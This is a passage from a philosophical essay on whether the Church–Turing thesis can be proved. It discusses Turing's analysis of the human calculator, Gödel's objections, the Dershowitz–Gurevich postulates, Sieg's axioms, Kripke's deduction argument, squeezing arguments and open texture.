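With ten symbols, the reading takes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 states for each of the person's states of mind, or 1,110 for ten states of mind. The walking takes more states, but only finitely many, because B and L are fixed. If the person observes squares that are far apart, the machine can mark them and walk from one mark to the next.

### Notes instead of states of mind

Some readers may doubt that states of mind are definite enough to count. In a further argument, Turing replaced them with written notes. A person can always break off from a calculation, forget it, and come back later, if a note explains how to go on. Turing imagined a person who works in "such a desultory manner" that they do only one step at a sitting. Each note must therefore tell the person how to carry out one step and how to write the next note. In the addition example, a note might read "There is 1 to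 carry. Add the column to the left of the last answer digit, then write a new note."

The symbols on the tape and the current note now determine the rest of the calculation. Turing wrote them in a single row, with a mark between them, and called this row the "state formula". He assumed that an axiom in first-order logic can express the rule for getting from one state formula to the next. A machine can then work out the successive state formulas by searching for proofs from this axiom, because Turing had already described how a machine can find every provable formula of first-order logic.

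In this version Turing didn't need to assume that the number of states of mind is finite, and he set no limit on the length of a note. The rule for getting from one note to the next does have to be finite.

### What Turing proved

Shagrir divides the main argument into a thesis and a theorem:

1. A person who calculates by rote is subject to Turing's conditions.
2. A Turing machine can compute any function that someone can calculate under those conditions.
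3. So a Turing machine can compute any function that a person can calculate by rote.

The second line is mathematics, and the simulation above is the main part of its proof. The first line is a claim about people, which Turing supports with his remarks about rows of nines and numbered theorems. If the first line is true, the Church–Turing thesis follows. Gandy thought Turing had in effect outlined a proof of the thesis, and he was right if the first line counts as something we know.

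This is a clear improvement on Church's step-by-step argument, in which Church simply interpreted "effectively calculable" rules as recursive ones. Turing argued that a machine can copy each step because the step changes at most one symbol, within view, according to a finite table. This required him to analyse steps simpler than those of arithmetic. In Gödel's definition of recursiveness, one calculates by substituting into equations, and a single substitution can replace a numeral of any length. Sieg (2020), in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, observes that a person subject to Turing's conditions could not do this in one step, because nobody can take in an arbitrarily long numeral at a glance.

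Turing's assumptions about human calculation are hard to state exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts nine features in his account of the human calculator, while Shagrir, following Sieg, reduces them to five conditions. Gurevich (2011), in *What is an algorithm?*, finds the analysis convincing but thinks it hard to say which first principles Turing believed all such calculations satisfy. He also notes that Turing explicitly dealt only with calculation on symbols. Turing's account therefore doesn't cover Euclid's subtraction method when someone applies it to lengths, because nobody can put an arbitrary length on a tape.

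### Why Gödel accepted it

Gödel doubted that either lambda-definability or recursiveness matched the informal notion, even after the two were proved equivalent. Turing's definition was easier to compare with that notion. In his 1937 review of Turing's paper, Church wrote that the definition makes the identification with effectiveness in the ordinary sense "evident immediately". Kennedy (2017), in *Gödel's Reception of Turing's Model of Computability*, describes a shift during the 1930s from understanding human calculability as calculability in a logic to seeing Turing's model as a better expression of human calculability.

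Gödel's own work also gave him a reason to want a general account of what people can do by rote. In 1931 he had proved that certain formal systems leave some statements of arithmetic undecided, and he wanted to extend this to every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it. As Shagrir points out, before 1936 one could still imagine a system in which people could check proofs by rote but the relation between a proof and its conclusion was not recursive. Gödel's theorem might have failed for such a system. Ruling this out required the general account, and in 1963 Gödel wrote that Turing's work had supplied a "precise and unquestionably adequate definition" of a formal system.

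There is some evidence that Gödel already had the concept in mind. In a 1933 lecture he explained that the rules of a formal system refer only to the outward form of formulas, so a machine or a person who knew no mathematics could apply them. This is close to the clerk Turing described in 1936. But Gödel described the concept without analysing it, and in 1934 it didn't lead him to accept any formal definition of calculability.

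Gödel's writings show a gradual change in why he accepted Turing's definition. In a draft lecture from the late 1930s, he wrote that Turing had established the correct definition of mechanical computability "beyond any doubt". His reason was Turing's theorem that the recursive functions are exactly those for which one can build a machine with finitely many parts to compute their values. Someone puts in a slip of paper with a number on it and turns a crank, and eventually the machine prints the value. Sieg (2006), in *On mind & Turing's machines*, concludes that Gödel was relying on this equivalence and not yet on Turing's account of how people calculate. In 1951 Gödel praised Turing for reducing finite procedures to machines with finitely many parts. Only in 1964 did he credit Turing with an analysis of the concept of a mechanical procedure, referring readers to the ninth section of Turing's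 paper.

### From page to tape

Turing said that the two-dimensional character of paper is "no essential of computation" and gave no argument. Gandy complained that Turing had dealt with this "much too briefly". On a page, a square is next to the one below it. If we copy the page onto a tape row by row, those two squares may be a thousand squares apart, and a step between them that was within the limit L may then be far outside it.

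The objection has a good answer for ordinary squared paper. A machine can copy the rows onto its tape one after another, with a special mark between them. To move down one square from the fortieth square of a row, it goes to the next mark and counts forty squares past it, ticking off squares in both rows to keep count. If the person writes beyond the edge of the page, the machine shifts the later rows along to make room. One step for the person may take the machine thousands of steps, but the thesis is about which functions people can calculate, not how quickly.

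In 2008 Gurevich and Dershowitz raised a more general version of the doubt, asking how certain it is that every elaborate arrangement of data can be encoded as a string. Sieg thinks that Turing took a problematic step even before he reduced the page to a one-dimensional tape, because he assumed that people calculate on pages, and they might use more general arrangements of symbols. With John Byrnes, Sieg extended the theorem to K-graphs, very general networks of linked symbols based on an idea of Kolmogorov and Uspenskii. Turing machines can still do everything that a person does with K-graphs if each step is bounded and local. Sieg doesn't regard the extended result as a proof of the thesis either, because someone still has to accept that it describes what people do.

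### A mind that develops

In a 1972 note, Gödel described what he called a philosophical error in Turing's work. He took Turing to have argued that "mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical procedures". According to Gödel, Turing had overlooked that the mind is "constantly developing". People understand abstract terms more precisely as they use them, and they keep adding new ones. The number of distinguishable states of mind may be finite at each stage and still "converge toward infinity" as the procedure goes on.

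Gödel's example was set theory, where mathematicians propose ever stronger axioms of infinity, which assert that larger and larger infinite sets exist. A systematic method for finding such axioms might settle questions that no single machine can. Gödel admitted that nobody understood the process of finding them well enough to turn it into a definite procedure.

Kleene dismissed the idea as "pie in the sky", because people must be able to state an algorithm's instructions completely, in finitely many words, before the calculation starts. Wang thought that if each stage of the mind's development followed computably from the last, a single self-modifying machine could go through the same stages. An endless supply of new states would therefore take people beyond Turing machines only if those states arose in a non-computable way.

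Sieg replies that Turing never made the claim Gödel attributed to him. On Sieg's account, Turing was describing the mind only while it carries out a calculation, and that use of the mind is static because following rules by rote shouldn't require any new understanding. Turing's 1936 paper supports this reading, since it leaves room for mathematicians to do more than follow one fixed procedure. He remarked that, so far as anyone knew, people might be able to calculate any given number of figures of the uncomputable sequence that records which machines are circle-free, though "not by a uniform process". After enough figures, they would need an essentially new method.

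Gödel rejected Turing's argument but still called the resulting definition unquestionably adequate, and Chen (2022) surveys the explanations for this in *Intuition and Ingenuity*. The logician Solomon Feferman suggested that Gödel rejected the argument about states of mind and accepted the one about written notes. Chen finds this artificial, since Turing presented the second as a modification of the first, and thinks that Kleene's reply also misses Gödel's point. In 1964 Gödel had written that the existence of finite procedures that are not mechanical "has nothing whatsoever to do with" whether Turing's definition of a mechanical procedure is adequate. I think this settles the matter for the Church–Turing thesis. Finding a new axiom by understanding a concept better takes insight, and effective procedures by definition don't require insight. Gödel's doubt about whether people have other reliable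 methods is a separate question.

### Senses or rules

Turing justified his conditions mostly by the limits of human sight and memory, but the thesis does not depend on exactly where those limits lie. People with better eyes could not calculate more functions, because a larger B would only make the table longer. The set of functions would change only if some capacity became infinite, as it does for a machine with infinitely many states.

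Chen reports that Shagrir, in a later paper, finds a different justification for finiteness in Gödel. On this reading, finiteness is part of the idea of a formal system, whose purpose is to let people settle questions by applying fixed rules to symbols. Finiteness needs no support from psychology, and Turing was wrong to base it on the limits of the human mind.

Neither justification seems to me enough alone. The idea of a rule explains why the instructions must be finite, since nobody can state or teach an infinite list of them, but it doesn't explain why each step must be small. "Write down 1 if this program halts and 0 if it doesn't" is a finite instruction, and it specifies exactly which answer is right. It fails because of a limit on what people can recognise immediately, since they can't tell whether a program halts just by looking at it. Turing's examples of the nines and the theorem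 numbers are therefore not superfluous, though the argument needs only the claim that immediate recognition has some limit.

### Turing's own judgement

Turing was more cautious about his argument than Gödel or Gandy. He wrote that all possible arguments for the thesis are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition", and therefore "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". He offered three kinds of support: a direct appeal to intuition, a proof that his definition is equivalent to another that may seem more natural, and examples of large classes of computable numbers. In 1954 he discussed a closely related claim, that every systematic method corresponds to a kind of puzzle in which one substitutes symbols for others. He wrote that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof", because its status lies between a theorem and a definition.

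Turing also didn't share Gödel's belief that the concept had been sharp all along. In a manuscript that Jack Copeland published in 2004, he compared "systematic method" to "vegetable", a word people understand well enough until they talk to a greengrocer or a microbiologist, or have to decide about rhubarb, tomatoes or coal gas. He wrote that an ordinary understanding of "systematic method" is not enough for logic, where one must be able to say whether any proposed method is allowable. On this account, his machines supplied a precision that the ordinary phrase lacked.

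## The view that the thesis can be proved

Kleene held that the Church–Turing thesis cannot be proved because "effectively calculable" is vague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this became the conventional view.

In 1990 Mendelson, who had answered Kalmár and Péter almost thirty years earlier, argued that vagueness is no obstacle to proving the thesis. Logicians already have a proof that connects the vague notion with an exact one, because they can show that people can calculate every partial recursive function by rote. People can calculate the basic functions this way, and they can also calculate any function built by composition, primitive recursion or unbounded search from functions they can already calculate. Mendelson counted this as half of the thesis. Textbooks treat it as obvious, and he called the argument "as clear a proof as I have seen in mathematics".

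The other half, that people can calculate only recursive functions, is harder to prove because a proof has to cover every effective procedure, including the doubtful cases. But vague notions can still have exact consequences. No exact number of people makes a crowd, but a crowd always has more than one person. To prove the harder half, one would need to find an exact condition that every effective procedure meets, then show that procedures meeting it compute only recursive functions.

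Mendelson also doubted that the exact notions are as exact as they look. Mathematicians define a function as a set of pairs, but he thought the notion of a set no clearer than that of a function. Anand's *Is there a duality in the classical acceptance of non-constructive, foundational, concepts* quotes passages in which he concluded that the ideas behind "partial recursive function" are no less vague than "effectively computable function", only more familiar. This goes too far, because people can disagree about whether guessing a digit in long division takes ingenuity, but not about whether a Turing machine has followed its table. Mendelson's case doesn't need the claim, since his proof of the easy half doesn't depend on it.

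In about 1934, Gödel suggested to Church that one might approach the harder half by taking effective calculability as an undefined notion, stating axioms for its generally accepted properties, and trying to "do something on that basis". Nobody found suitable axioms for decades. In a 1967 textbook, the logician Joseph Shoenfield explained the difficulty. Suppose that someone calculates F(a) by writing down a series of numbers, and a function G gives each new number from the earlier ones. If G and the test for having finished are both recursive, then F is recursive too. But all we know about G is that people can calculate it, which is also all we knew about F. Shoenfield could add only that G must be very simple, because it describes a single step. To avoid this circularity, the axioms have to set an exact limit on what one step can do.

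### Four postulates

*A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis* (Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) states four postulates, three of which Gurevich had published in 2000. Euclid's division method satisfies all four.

The postulate of *sequential time* is that an algorithm has a set of states and a rule that takes each state to at most one next state. In Euclid's method the states are pairs of numbers, and the calculation for 1071 and 462 goes through (1071, 462), (462, 147), (147, 21) and (21, 0). The pair (147, 21) leads to (21, 0) however the calculation reached it. The pair (21, 0) has no next state, so the method stops. Methods that toss coins, wait for outside advice or change continuously do not satisfy this postulate.

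The postulate of *abstract state* is that each state is a structure, meaning a collection of objects with named functions on them. For Euclid's method the objects are the whole numbers, and the names stand for 0, the remainder function and two variables, m and n. A step can change the values of the variables, but it can't add objects or names. The method must also work in the same way on any two structures that differ only in what their objects are. Someone who finds remainders in binary goes through the same three divisions as someone who uses decimals. A method can refer to a number's last digit only if "last digit" is one of its named functions.

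The objects need not be symbols. Lengths, with subtraction and comparison, also form a structure, so Euclid's subtraction method satisfies the postulates even when applied to lengths, a case that Turing's analysis did not cover.

The *bounded exploration* postulate limits each step by requiring every algorithm to have a fixed, finite list of expressions whose values determine everything the step changes. For Euclid's method the list is m, n, 0 and the remainder of m divided by n. Two states that agree on these four values change in the same way, and the four expressions are enough even when the numbers have a hundred digits. A method for finding primes that crosses out every multiple of 7 in a table in one step violates the postulate, because a longer table means more changes per step and no fixed list is enough. The method satisfies the postulate if it crosses out one multiple at a time.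 Dershowitz and Gurevich present the postulate as an answer to the question Kolmogorov left open in 1953 of what it means to limit the complexity of a step.

These three postulates still allow too much. If one of the named functions gave 1 for every program that halts and 0 for every other program, a method could solve the halting problem in one step. *Means-Fit Effectivity* (Gurevich 2020) explains that the three postulates were written mainly with engineering in mind, where people use whatever tools they have.

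The fourth postulate therefore restricts the *initial states*. A calculation may start only with its inputs, the logical operations and basic arithmetic, which consists of 0, adding 1, addition, subtraction, multiplication, division that ignores any remainder, and comparison. Everything else must be blank, because a table filled in beforehand could hold the answers to the halting problem. The remainder function is not on the list, but Euclid's method can use m − n × (m ÷ n) instead. For 1071 and 462 this gives 1071 − 462 × 2 = 147.

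### From the postulates to recursive functions

The proof has two parts. The first is a result Gurevich had shown in 2000, that for any method satisfying the first three postulates, there is an *abstract state machine* that goes through the same states. Its program is a finite list of conditional assignments. For Euclid's method, one line is enough: if n is not 0, set m to n and, at the same time, n to the remainder of m divided by n.

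A finite program is always enough because a step can assign only values that the listed expressions already have. Suppose a step assigned some other object. Replacing that object throughout the state with a completely new one gives another state of the method, since the two differ only in what their objects are. Every listed expression has the same value in both states, so by bounded exploration the step must assign the same object in both. This is impossible, because the second state does not contain that object.

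A similar replacement argument shows that the choice of assignments depends only on which listed expressions have equal values. Four expressions can be equal or unequal in only fifteen patterns, so a program for Euclid's method would never need more than fifteen lines. Any other finite list also has only finitely many patterns.

The other part of the proof uses the fourth postulate. Everything except the inputs is blank at the start, and each step changes a limited number of values, so a finite list can record every value set so far. An ordinary computer program can keep this list, look up the values it needs, do the arithmetic and add the new values. Such programs compute only partial recursive functions. Therefore, every numerical function computed by a method satisfying the four postulates is partial recursive, a theorem that Dershowitz and Gurevich call "Church's Thesis".

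They also prove a version for methods that use strings, networks or other objects along the way. This version requires some way of numbering the objects that turns the method's given operations into recursive functions. Dershowitz and Falkovich (2012), in *A Formalization and Proof of the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, use closely related postulates to prove that a Turing machine can do the same work in time at most polynomial in the original time and the size of the input.

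The theorem doesn't mention effective calculability, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is not the thesis that Church stated. Deriving the thesis from the theorem requires the premise that every effective procedure satisfies the postulates. The sequential-time postulate is hard to doubt for work that people do by rote. For the abstract-state postulate, Dershowitz and Gurevich appeal to mathematicians' long experience of presenting every kind of static situation as a structure. This is inductive evidence, like Kleene's survey of calculable functions, though it concerns states instead of functions.

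The proof depends most on the fourth postulate, which restricts initial states. Bounded exploration limits how many operations a step can use, but not what each operation does. Suppose someone discovered an operation on some new kind of object that people could carry out by rote and no recursive function could reproduce. A method that used it could satisfy the first three postulates, and only the fourth would exclude it. Gurevich acknowledges this difficulty for methods that work on data other than numbers: "The obvious problem is: Which datastructures are reasonable?"

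### Limits on the person

Sieg condenses Turing's conditions on the person who calculates into two axioms. *Boundedness* limits what the person can recognise at a glance and how many states of mind matter, and *locality* limits each step to symbols that are in view or nearby.

Sieg turned these into formal axioms in 2008. A state is a finite arrangement of symbols that includes the person's state of mind. In each state the calculator works on exactly one part, which fits one of a finite list of patterns. The pattern determines what replaces that part, and everything else stays the same. In the tens column of 358 + 467, for example, the part is the 5, the 6 and the carried 1. Sieg proved that a Turing machine can compute anything that such a calculator can compute.

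Sieg's axioms restrict which operations can be single steps, a matter that Dershowitz and Gurevich leave to their fourth postulate. In Dershowitz and Gurevich's framework, multiplying two 100-digit numbers can be a single step. Sieg's calculator can take in only a limited number of digits at once, so if the limit is below 200, it has to work through the numbers piece by piece. Each piece is a replacement from a finite list, so nobody has to judge separately whether multiplication is an acceptable operation.

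In return, Sieg has to assume in advance that states are finite sets built up from basic objects, a format he took from Gandy. Dershowitz and Gurevich object that strings, networks and nested sets come with different operations, and that representing one kind of object by another might change what people can compute with it. Sieg's argument therefore also needs the premise that people can put every calculation into his format without loss.

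In *Church without Dogma* (2008), Sieg hoped to bypass the debate about whether the thesis is provable. He offers the axioms as the kind of characterisation of "mechanical procedure" that Gödel had suggested, and mathematicians can then study them directly. But the debate returns when we apply the results. To conclude that no human method decides which first-order formulas are valid, we must still accept that human methods satisfy the axioms.

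### Calculation as deduction

The American philosopher Saul Kripke wanted to rely less on Turing's picture of the clerk. In *From the Church-Turing Thesis to the First-Order Algorithm Theorem* (2000), he complained that logicians had put too much emphasis on Turing's paper as the justification for the thesis, and that some even said Turing had proved a theorem. Kripke's alternative, published in 2013, starts from the idea that a calculation is a mathematical argument whose steps follow from the instructions.

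Euclid's method shows how this works. Let stage(t, m, n) mean that after t steps the two numbers are m and n. The input and the instructions then become two premises:

- stage(0, 1071, 462)
- For all t, m and n, if stage(t, m, n) and n is not 0, then stage(t + 1, n, the remainder of m divided by n).

Together with some facts of arithmetic, such as that 1071 divided by 462 leaves 147, these premises imply stage(3, 21, 0). The general argument has three steps:

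1. The result of a calculation follows logically from the instructions, the input and ordinary facts of mathematics.
2. People can state all of these in a first-order language.
3. By Gödel's completeness theorem, whatever follows from first-order premises has a formal proof from them, so a machine that searches through all the proofs will find the result.

Church's step-by-step argument also ended with a search through proofs, but Church allowed any system of logic and had to assume that its rules were recursive. Kripke needs only first-order logic, whose rules a machine can plainly apply, and the completeness theorem guarantees that every consequence has a proof. Kripke's argument therefore has better support at the step where Church's was weakest.

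The case for a proof depends mainly on the premise that every mathematical argument can be put into first-order form. Logicians call this premise "Hilbert's thesis", a name that goes back to Jon Barwise in 1977. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the name potentially misleading, because Hilbert thought second-order logic indispensable. It also suggests that Turing might have counted the premise among the claims that rest on intuition.

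The idea that calculation is deduction leads to the Church–Turing thesis only if the deduction is first-order. Second-order logic can also make statements about all properties, so it can state that any property holds of every whole number if it holds of 0 and always passes from one number to the next. Axioms that include this one can describe the whole numbers completely, so every truth about which programs halt follows from them. The right output for the instruction "write 1 if program n halts and 0 if it doesn't" therefore always follows from second-order premises, but no machine can always find it, because such a machine would solve the halting problem. First-order axioms always leave some of these outputs undecided.

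One can defend the restriction to first-order logic by saying that people who calculate must be able to see that each step follows, and nobody can see this for a second-order consequence without a proof. This is a good reason, but it means that Kripke's argument still depends on what people can recognise, the question Turing tried to answer with rows of nines, although it assumes much less about eyesight and paper.

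### The squeezing argument

Kreisel, who had asked what excludes a systematic error, published an argument in 1967 that is now a model for handling informal notions. According to *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021), it is one of the two arguments for which philosophers know him best. Kreisel's subject was logical validity, which informally means truth under every reading whatever. The textbook definition covers only readings in which the objects form a set, and so leaves out the reading in which "everything" means all sets, because no set contains them all. The two notions might therefore differ. Kreisel argued that they don't:

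1. Every formula with a formal proof is valid in the informal sense, because each step of a proof preserves truth under any reading.
2. Every formula that is valid in the informal sense is true in all the textbook structures, because each of them is a reading.
3. Every formula that is true in all the textbook structures has a formal proof, by Gödel's completeness theorem.

The informal notion lies between two exact ones that turn out to coincide, so it coincides with them.

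The British logician Peter Smith applied this to calculability in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010). He claims that one can informally prove Church's thesis, though he admits that this is still a minority view. The lower limit is the class of recursive functions, since people can calculate all of them by rote. The upper limit is the class of functions that Kolmogorov–Uspenskii machines can compute. These machines work on a network of cells instead of a tape. Each cell holds a symbol and has a limited number of links to other cells, and each step changes only the part of the network near one active cell. Kolmogorov and Uspenskii proved that their machines compute exactly the partial recursive functions. If every effective procedure can run on such a machine, nothing lies between the two limits.

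This gives the most direct answer to Kleene's worry about vagueness. People may never agree on whether dividing a hundred-digit number is one step or many, or on exactly when a pupil's guess becomes rote. But if all the doubtful methods lie between the two limits, these disagreements don't affect which functions people can calculate. In *Squeezing arguments*, Smith (2010) holds that a rough explanation and some examples can be enough to fix exactly which things a word applies to, and uses "computable function" as an example. He takes the thesis to be about the phrase's reference, the functions it picks out, rather than its meaning.

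The argument depends mainly on the upper limit. Dershowitz and Gurevich deny that every algorithm's states fit the constraints of these machines, since a method might use a network in which one item has links to any number of others. Smith can reply that the argument concerns functions, not methods. Replacing an item that has a thousand links with a chain of cells that have a few links each gives the same result in more steps. That works for the networks we know about, but the premise has to hold for every effective procedure.

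The mathematician Timothy Chow made a more general objection on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics (Chow 2016, in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*). He argued that the mathematical part of a squeezing argument covers only exact classes, showing that any class between the two limits must equal both of them. A conclusion about the informal notion also requires the assumption that any class that faithfully represents it lies between those limits, and no theorem establishes this.

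*In Defense of the Unprovability of the Church-Turing Thesis* also attacks Smith's argument. One of its authors believes the thesis is false because human minds can do more than any Turing machine. Even if they can, that would not refute the thesis, for the same reason that Gödel's claim that the mind keeps developing doesn't.

### Whether the thesis has only moved

Chow's objection applies to all four attempts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about proofs of Church's thesis from axioms about effective calculability. Such a proof assumes that the axioms fit effective calculability, and anyone who doubts this has no reason to accept the conclusion. The proof replaces one unproved thesis with another "seemingly of the same nature". On this view the situation has not changed since Turing, whose conditions also needed a separate argument.

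One reply is that the axioms are more evident than the thesis. It is easier to find reasons for believing them, although together they can't be more likely to be true than the thesis, because they imply it. "People can calculate only recursive functions" is a claim about an infinite class of functions, and nobody can see directly that it is true. "A person can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance" is a claim about a single moment of work, and most people can test it by glancing at a row of sixteen nines and trying to say how many there are.

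Another reply is that every proof about something informal begins with a premise of this kind. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler proved that nobody could walk through Königsberg and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. A walker who passes through a district uses one bridge to enter and another to leave, so every district except those where the walk starts and ends must have an even number of bridges. All four districts had an odd number. "Walk" is not a mathematical term, and Euler had to assume that people get from one district to another only by bridge. People still accept his proof as one about walks, not only about diagrams. Turing took the same step in 1954, when he wrote that to treat a puzzle seriously, one must replace it with "its mathematical equivalent".

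The comparison helps the defenders of proof only up to a point, because anyone with a map could check Euler's assumption about one city, while the axioms for calculation have to hold for every method that anyone will ever devise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that nobody has yet shown with mathematical certainty that Turing's account of human calculation is correct, and sides with Turing in preferring propaganda to proof. Dershowitz and Gurevich report that Janet Folina doesn't accept even the argument for the easy half as a proof, because it involves the informal notion. That standard is too strict, since it would also rule out Euler's result about Königsberg. Vagueness alone therefore doesn't make the thesis unprovable, but the harder half lacks a premise as plain as Euler's.

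Gurevich and Dershowitz themselves treat their theorem as reducing the thesis to simpler claims, which people still have to judge. Gurevich describes the derivation for arithmetic as the "minimum task" in verifying the thesis. In their joint paper, they write that Post's "continual verification" can now focus on whether each axiom holds universally. They add that anyone who believes that some effective function is not recursive must reject at least one of the axioms.

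These postulates make it easier to see what is at issue in older disputes. Kalmár's instruction to look for a proof "by any correct means" violates sequential time, and Gödel's developing mind, which acquires new terms, violates the requirement that all states share one finite vocabulary. Neither is a counterexample to the thesis unless someone shows that the procedure is effective.

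## The view that the informal notion is open and still growing

Anyone trying to prove that every effective procedure satisfies certain axioms must assume that people already have a settled idea of which procedures are effective. Turing's comparison of "systematic method" with "vegetable" suggests that they may not. He asked, for example, whether the lettuce he had eaten at lunch had yet become animal. A biologist could describe the digestion fully without answering this, because people have never needed a rule for half-digested lettuce. They would have to invent one, and they might reasonably choose different rules. If "systematic method" is similar, then in 1936 the informal notion had no complete boundary for a formal model to match.

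### Open texture

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this feature of words *open texture*. A word has open texture if a case can turn up in which neither people's past use of the word nor the facts determine whether it applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back to life. *Open Texture and Analyticity* quotes him asking whether this would be a new species or "a cat with extraordinary properties". "Mother" became a real example once one woman could provide the egg, another carry the child and a third raise it.

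Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness. The doubtful cases of "tall" lie on a familiar scale, while cases of open texture are of a kind nobody had considered. This matters for the squeezing argument, which still works with doubtful procedures as long as they lie between two limits. If the informal notion has open texture, someone may find a procedure that nobody had in mind when choosing the limits.

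Waismann thought that mathematical terms were "closed". Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, disagrees, citing "polyhedron" as an example. Euler noticed that in familiar solids the number of corners, minus edges, plus faces, is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Some mathematicians answered that the hollow cube was not a real polyhedron, and others looked for a more general theorem that included it. Euclid had proved theorems about polyhedra, but nothing in his use of the word settled whether the hollow cube was one. Shapiro and Roberts (2021), in *Open Texture and Mathematics*, connect mathematics' resistance to open texture with the requirement that proofs be rigorous, and "polyhedron" too eventually received a rigorous definition.

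Shapiro had already applied the idea to computability in *Computability, Proof, and Open-Texture* (2006). He thinks it was still open in the early 1930s whether a calculation must be practical. Calculating a version of Ackermann's function for the inputs 5 and 5 would take more particles than the universe contains, and logicians could have refused to call such a function calculable. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) explores this alternative. It reworks Turing's argument with the requirement that every step be feasible, and arrives at Turing machines with a limit on their time and space.

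The other question is what an algorithm must do to compute a partial function. Let k(n) be 1 if program n halts, and let it have no value otherwise. Logicians now call k computable, because a person can run program n and write 1 if it halts. The philosophers Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley objected in 2013 that an algorithm should also indicate when there is no value, for example by halting without a number. By their standard k is not computable, because an algorithm that did this for k would solve the halting problem. Shapiro thinks that nothing people had said or done by the 1930s settled which standard was right. Logicians kept the first, which proved fruitful because the theory depends on procedures that may run forever.

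The two standards agree on every function that has a value for all inputs, and Church's 1936 thesis was about such functions. The example therefore shows that the informal notion had a gap, but not that the gap affected Church's claim.

### Replacing a concept

If the informal notion had gaps, a formal definition has to do more than match it. In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word *explication* for replacing an inexact concept with an exact one. He asked that the new concept be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful in producing general laws or theorems, and as simple as the other three requirements allow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of "planet", which astronomers redefined in 2006. Their definition excluded Pluto, which people had called a planet for more than seventy years, but it separated bodies that dominate their orbits from those that share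 them with many others. The philosopher Neil Tennant thinks Turing's explication of computability stands out for its "amazing conceptual economy".

On this view, people should ask how well "computable" can replace "effectively calculable", and not only whether the Church–Turing thesis is true. That fits Turing's remark that such a claim lies between a theorem and a definition. Similarity to the informal notion still matters more here than it did for planets. The primitive recursive functions are exactly defined, simple and rich in theorems, but they leave out Ackermann's function. Showing that no method solves Hilbert and Ackermann's decision problem requires a concept that covers every method they would have accepted. The conclusion still holds if the concept also covers calculations too long for anyone to finish.

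An inexact notion can have more than one good explication. De Benedetto (2021) argues in *Explication as a Three-Step Procedure* that Sieg's axioms and the postulates of Dershowitz and Gurevich explicate effective calculability in different ways. De Benedetto traces Sieg's axioms to Turing's analysis of a person calculating, and the postulates to Kolmogorov's analysis of a process that advances in bounded steps. Carnap's account has only two stages, the inexact concept and the exact one. De Benedetto adds a stage between them, in which people can sharpen the informal notion in different ways before they formalise it. The two sharpened notions differ on Euclid's subtraction method for lengths, which satisfies the first three postulates but is not covered by Turing's analysis.

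### Algorithms and numbers

Shapiro thinks the notion of computability was once open and that the Church–Turing thesis has since, arguably, closed it. Gurevich thinks the notion of an algorithm is still expanding. In *What is an algorithm?*, he compares it with the notion of a number, as Andreas Blass suggested. A definition that covered every kind of number known in 1800 would have left out Hamilton's quaternions and Cantor's infinite numbers. Similarly, nearly all algorithms before the 1950s were sequential, and people have since added parallel, distributed, interactive, randomised and quantum ones, as well as algorithms that learn from data. Gurevich concludes that one can define a mature kind of algorithm exactly, as the postulates do for sequential algorithms, but that nobody can yet define algorithms in general.

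*Unconstrained Church-Turing Thesis Cannot Possibly Be True* (Gurevich, 2019) applies this view to the Church-Turing thesis. Gurevich considers the thesis proved for the algorithms people knew in the 1930s, but argues that the "unconstrained" thesis, which covers effective algorithms of every kind, including future ones, "cannot possibly be true". Quisani, the fictional student in the paper's dialogue, reasonably objects that people can add and multiply numbers of every kind, so perhaps all kinds of algorithm also have something in common, which might be that they compute only what Turing machines compute. The comparison with numbers can't rule this out, so one has to examine the different kinds of algorithm themselves.

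### The newer kinds

Turing's clerk writes symbols on paper and starts with everything needed for the calculation. Each small step determines the next, and the clerk reaches the answer after finitely many steps. Every procedure below violates at least one of these conditions.

Ruler-and-compass constructions are older than Euclid, but they work on lengths instead of symbols. Someone drawing a circle uses in one movement a length that might take infinitely many digits to write down. Constructions therefore compute functions from lengths to lengths that no Turing machine can. But they compute no new functions of whole numbers, because from starting points with whole-number coordinates they reach only points whose coordinates can be produced by arithmetic and square roots, and a Turing machine can calculate exactly with those numbers.

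Rounding the lengths to decimals can change whether the method stops. Euclid's subtraction method never ends for the exact side and diagonal of a square, but if the side is 1 and the diagonal is rounded to 1.414, it stops and gives 0.002 as a common measure.

Gurevich (2025), in *Basic interactive algorithms*, uses another construction to examine whether each step must determine the next. It draws a tangent to a circle with centre p from a point q outside it:

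1. Find the midpoint r between p and q.
2. Draw the circle around r that passes through q.
3. Choose a point s where the two circles meet.
4. Draw the line through q and s.

The line is a tangent because pq is a diameter of the second circle, so the angle at s is a right angle. But the circles meet at two points, and the instructions do not determine which one to use. Gurevich keeps the traditional view that algorithms are deterministic, and treats the choice as made outside the algorithm, by the person using the compass.

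Some methods in numerical mathematics treat a real number, with all its digits, as a single object. Bisection solves an equation by repeatedly halving an interval and keeping the half in which the function changes sign. Each step tests whether some value is below 0, but a clerk who has read a million zeros after a decimal point still can't tell whether the number is exactly 0. Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale described machines that do such arithmetic and comparisons exactly. These machines can compute functions of whole numbers that no Turing machine can, but only if the program already contains the answers. For example, it could contain a constant whose nth binary digit is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it doesn't. The machine can read off every answer by repeatedly doubling the constant, comparing it with 1 and subtracting 1 where possible. If the program's constants and inputs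 are all whole numbers, every value is a fraction, which a Turing machine can also handle exactly.

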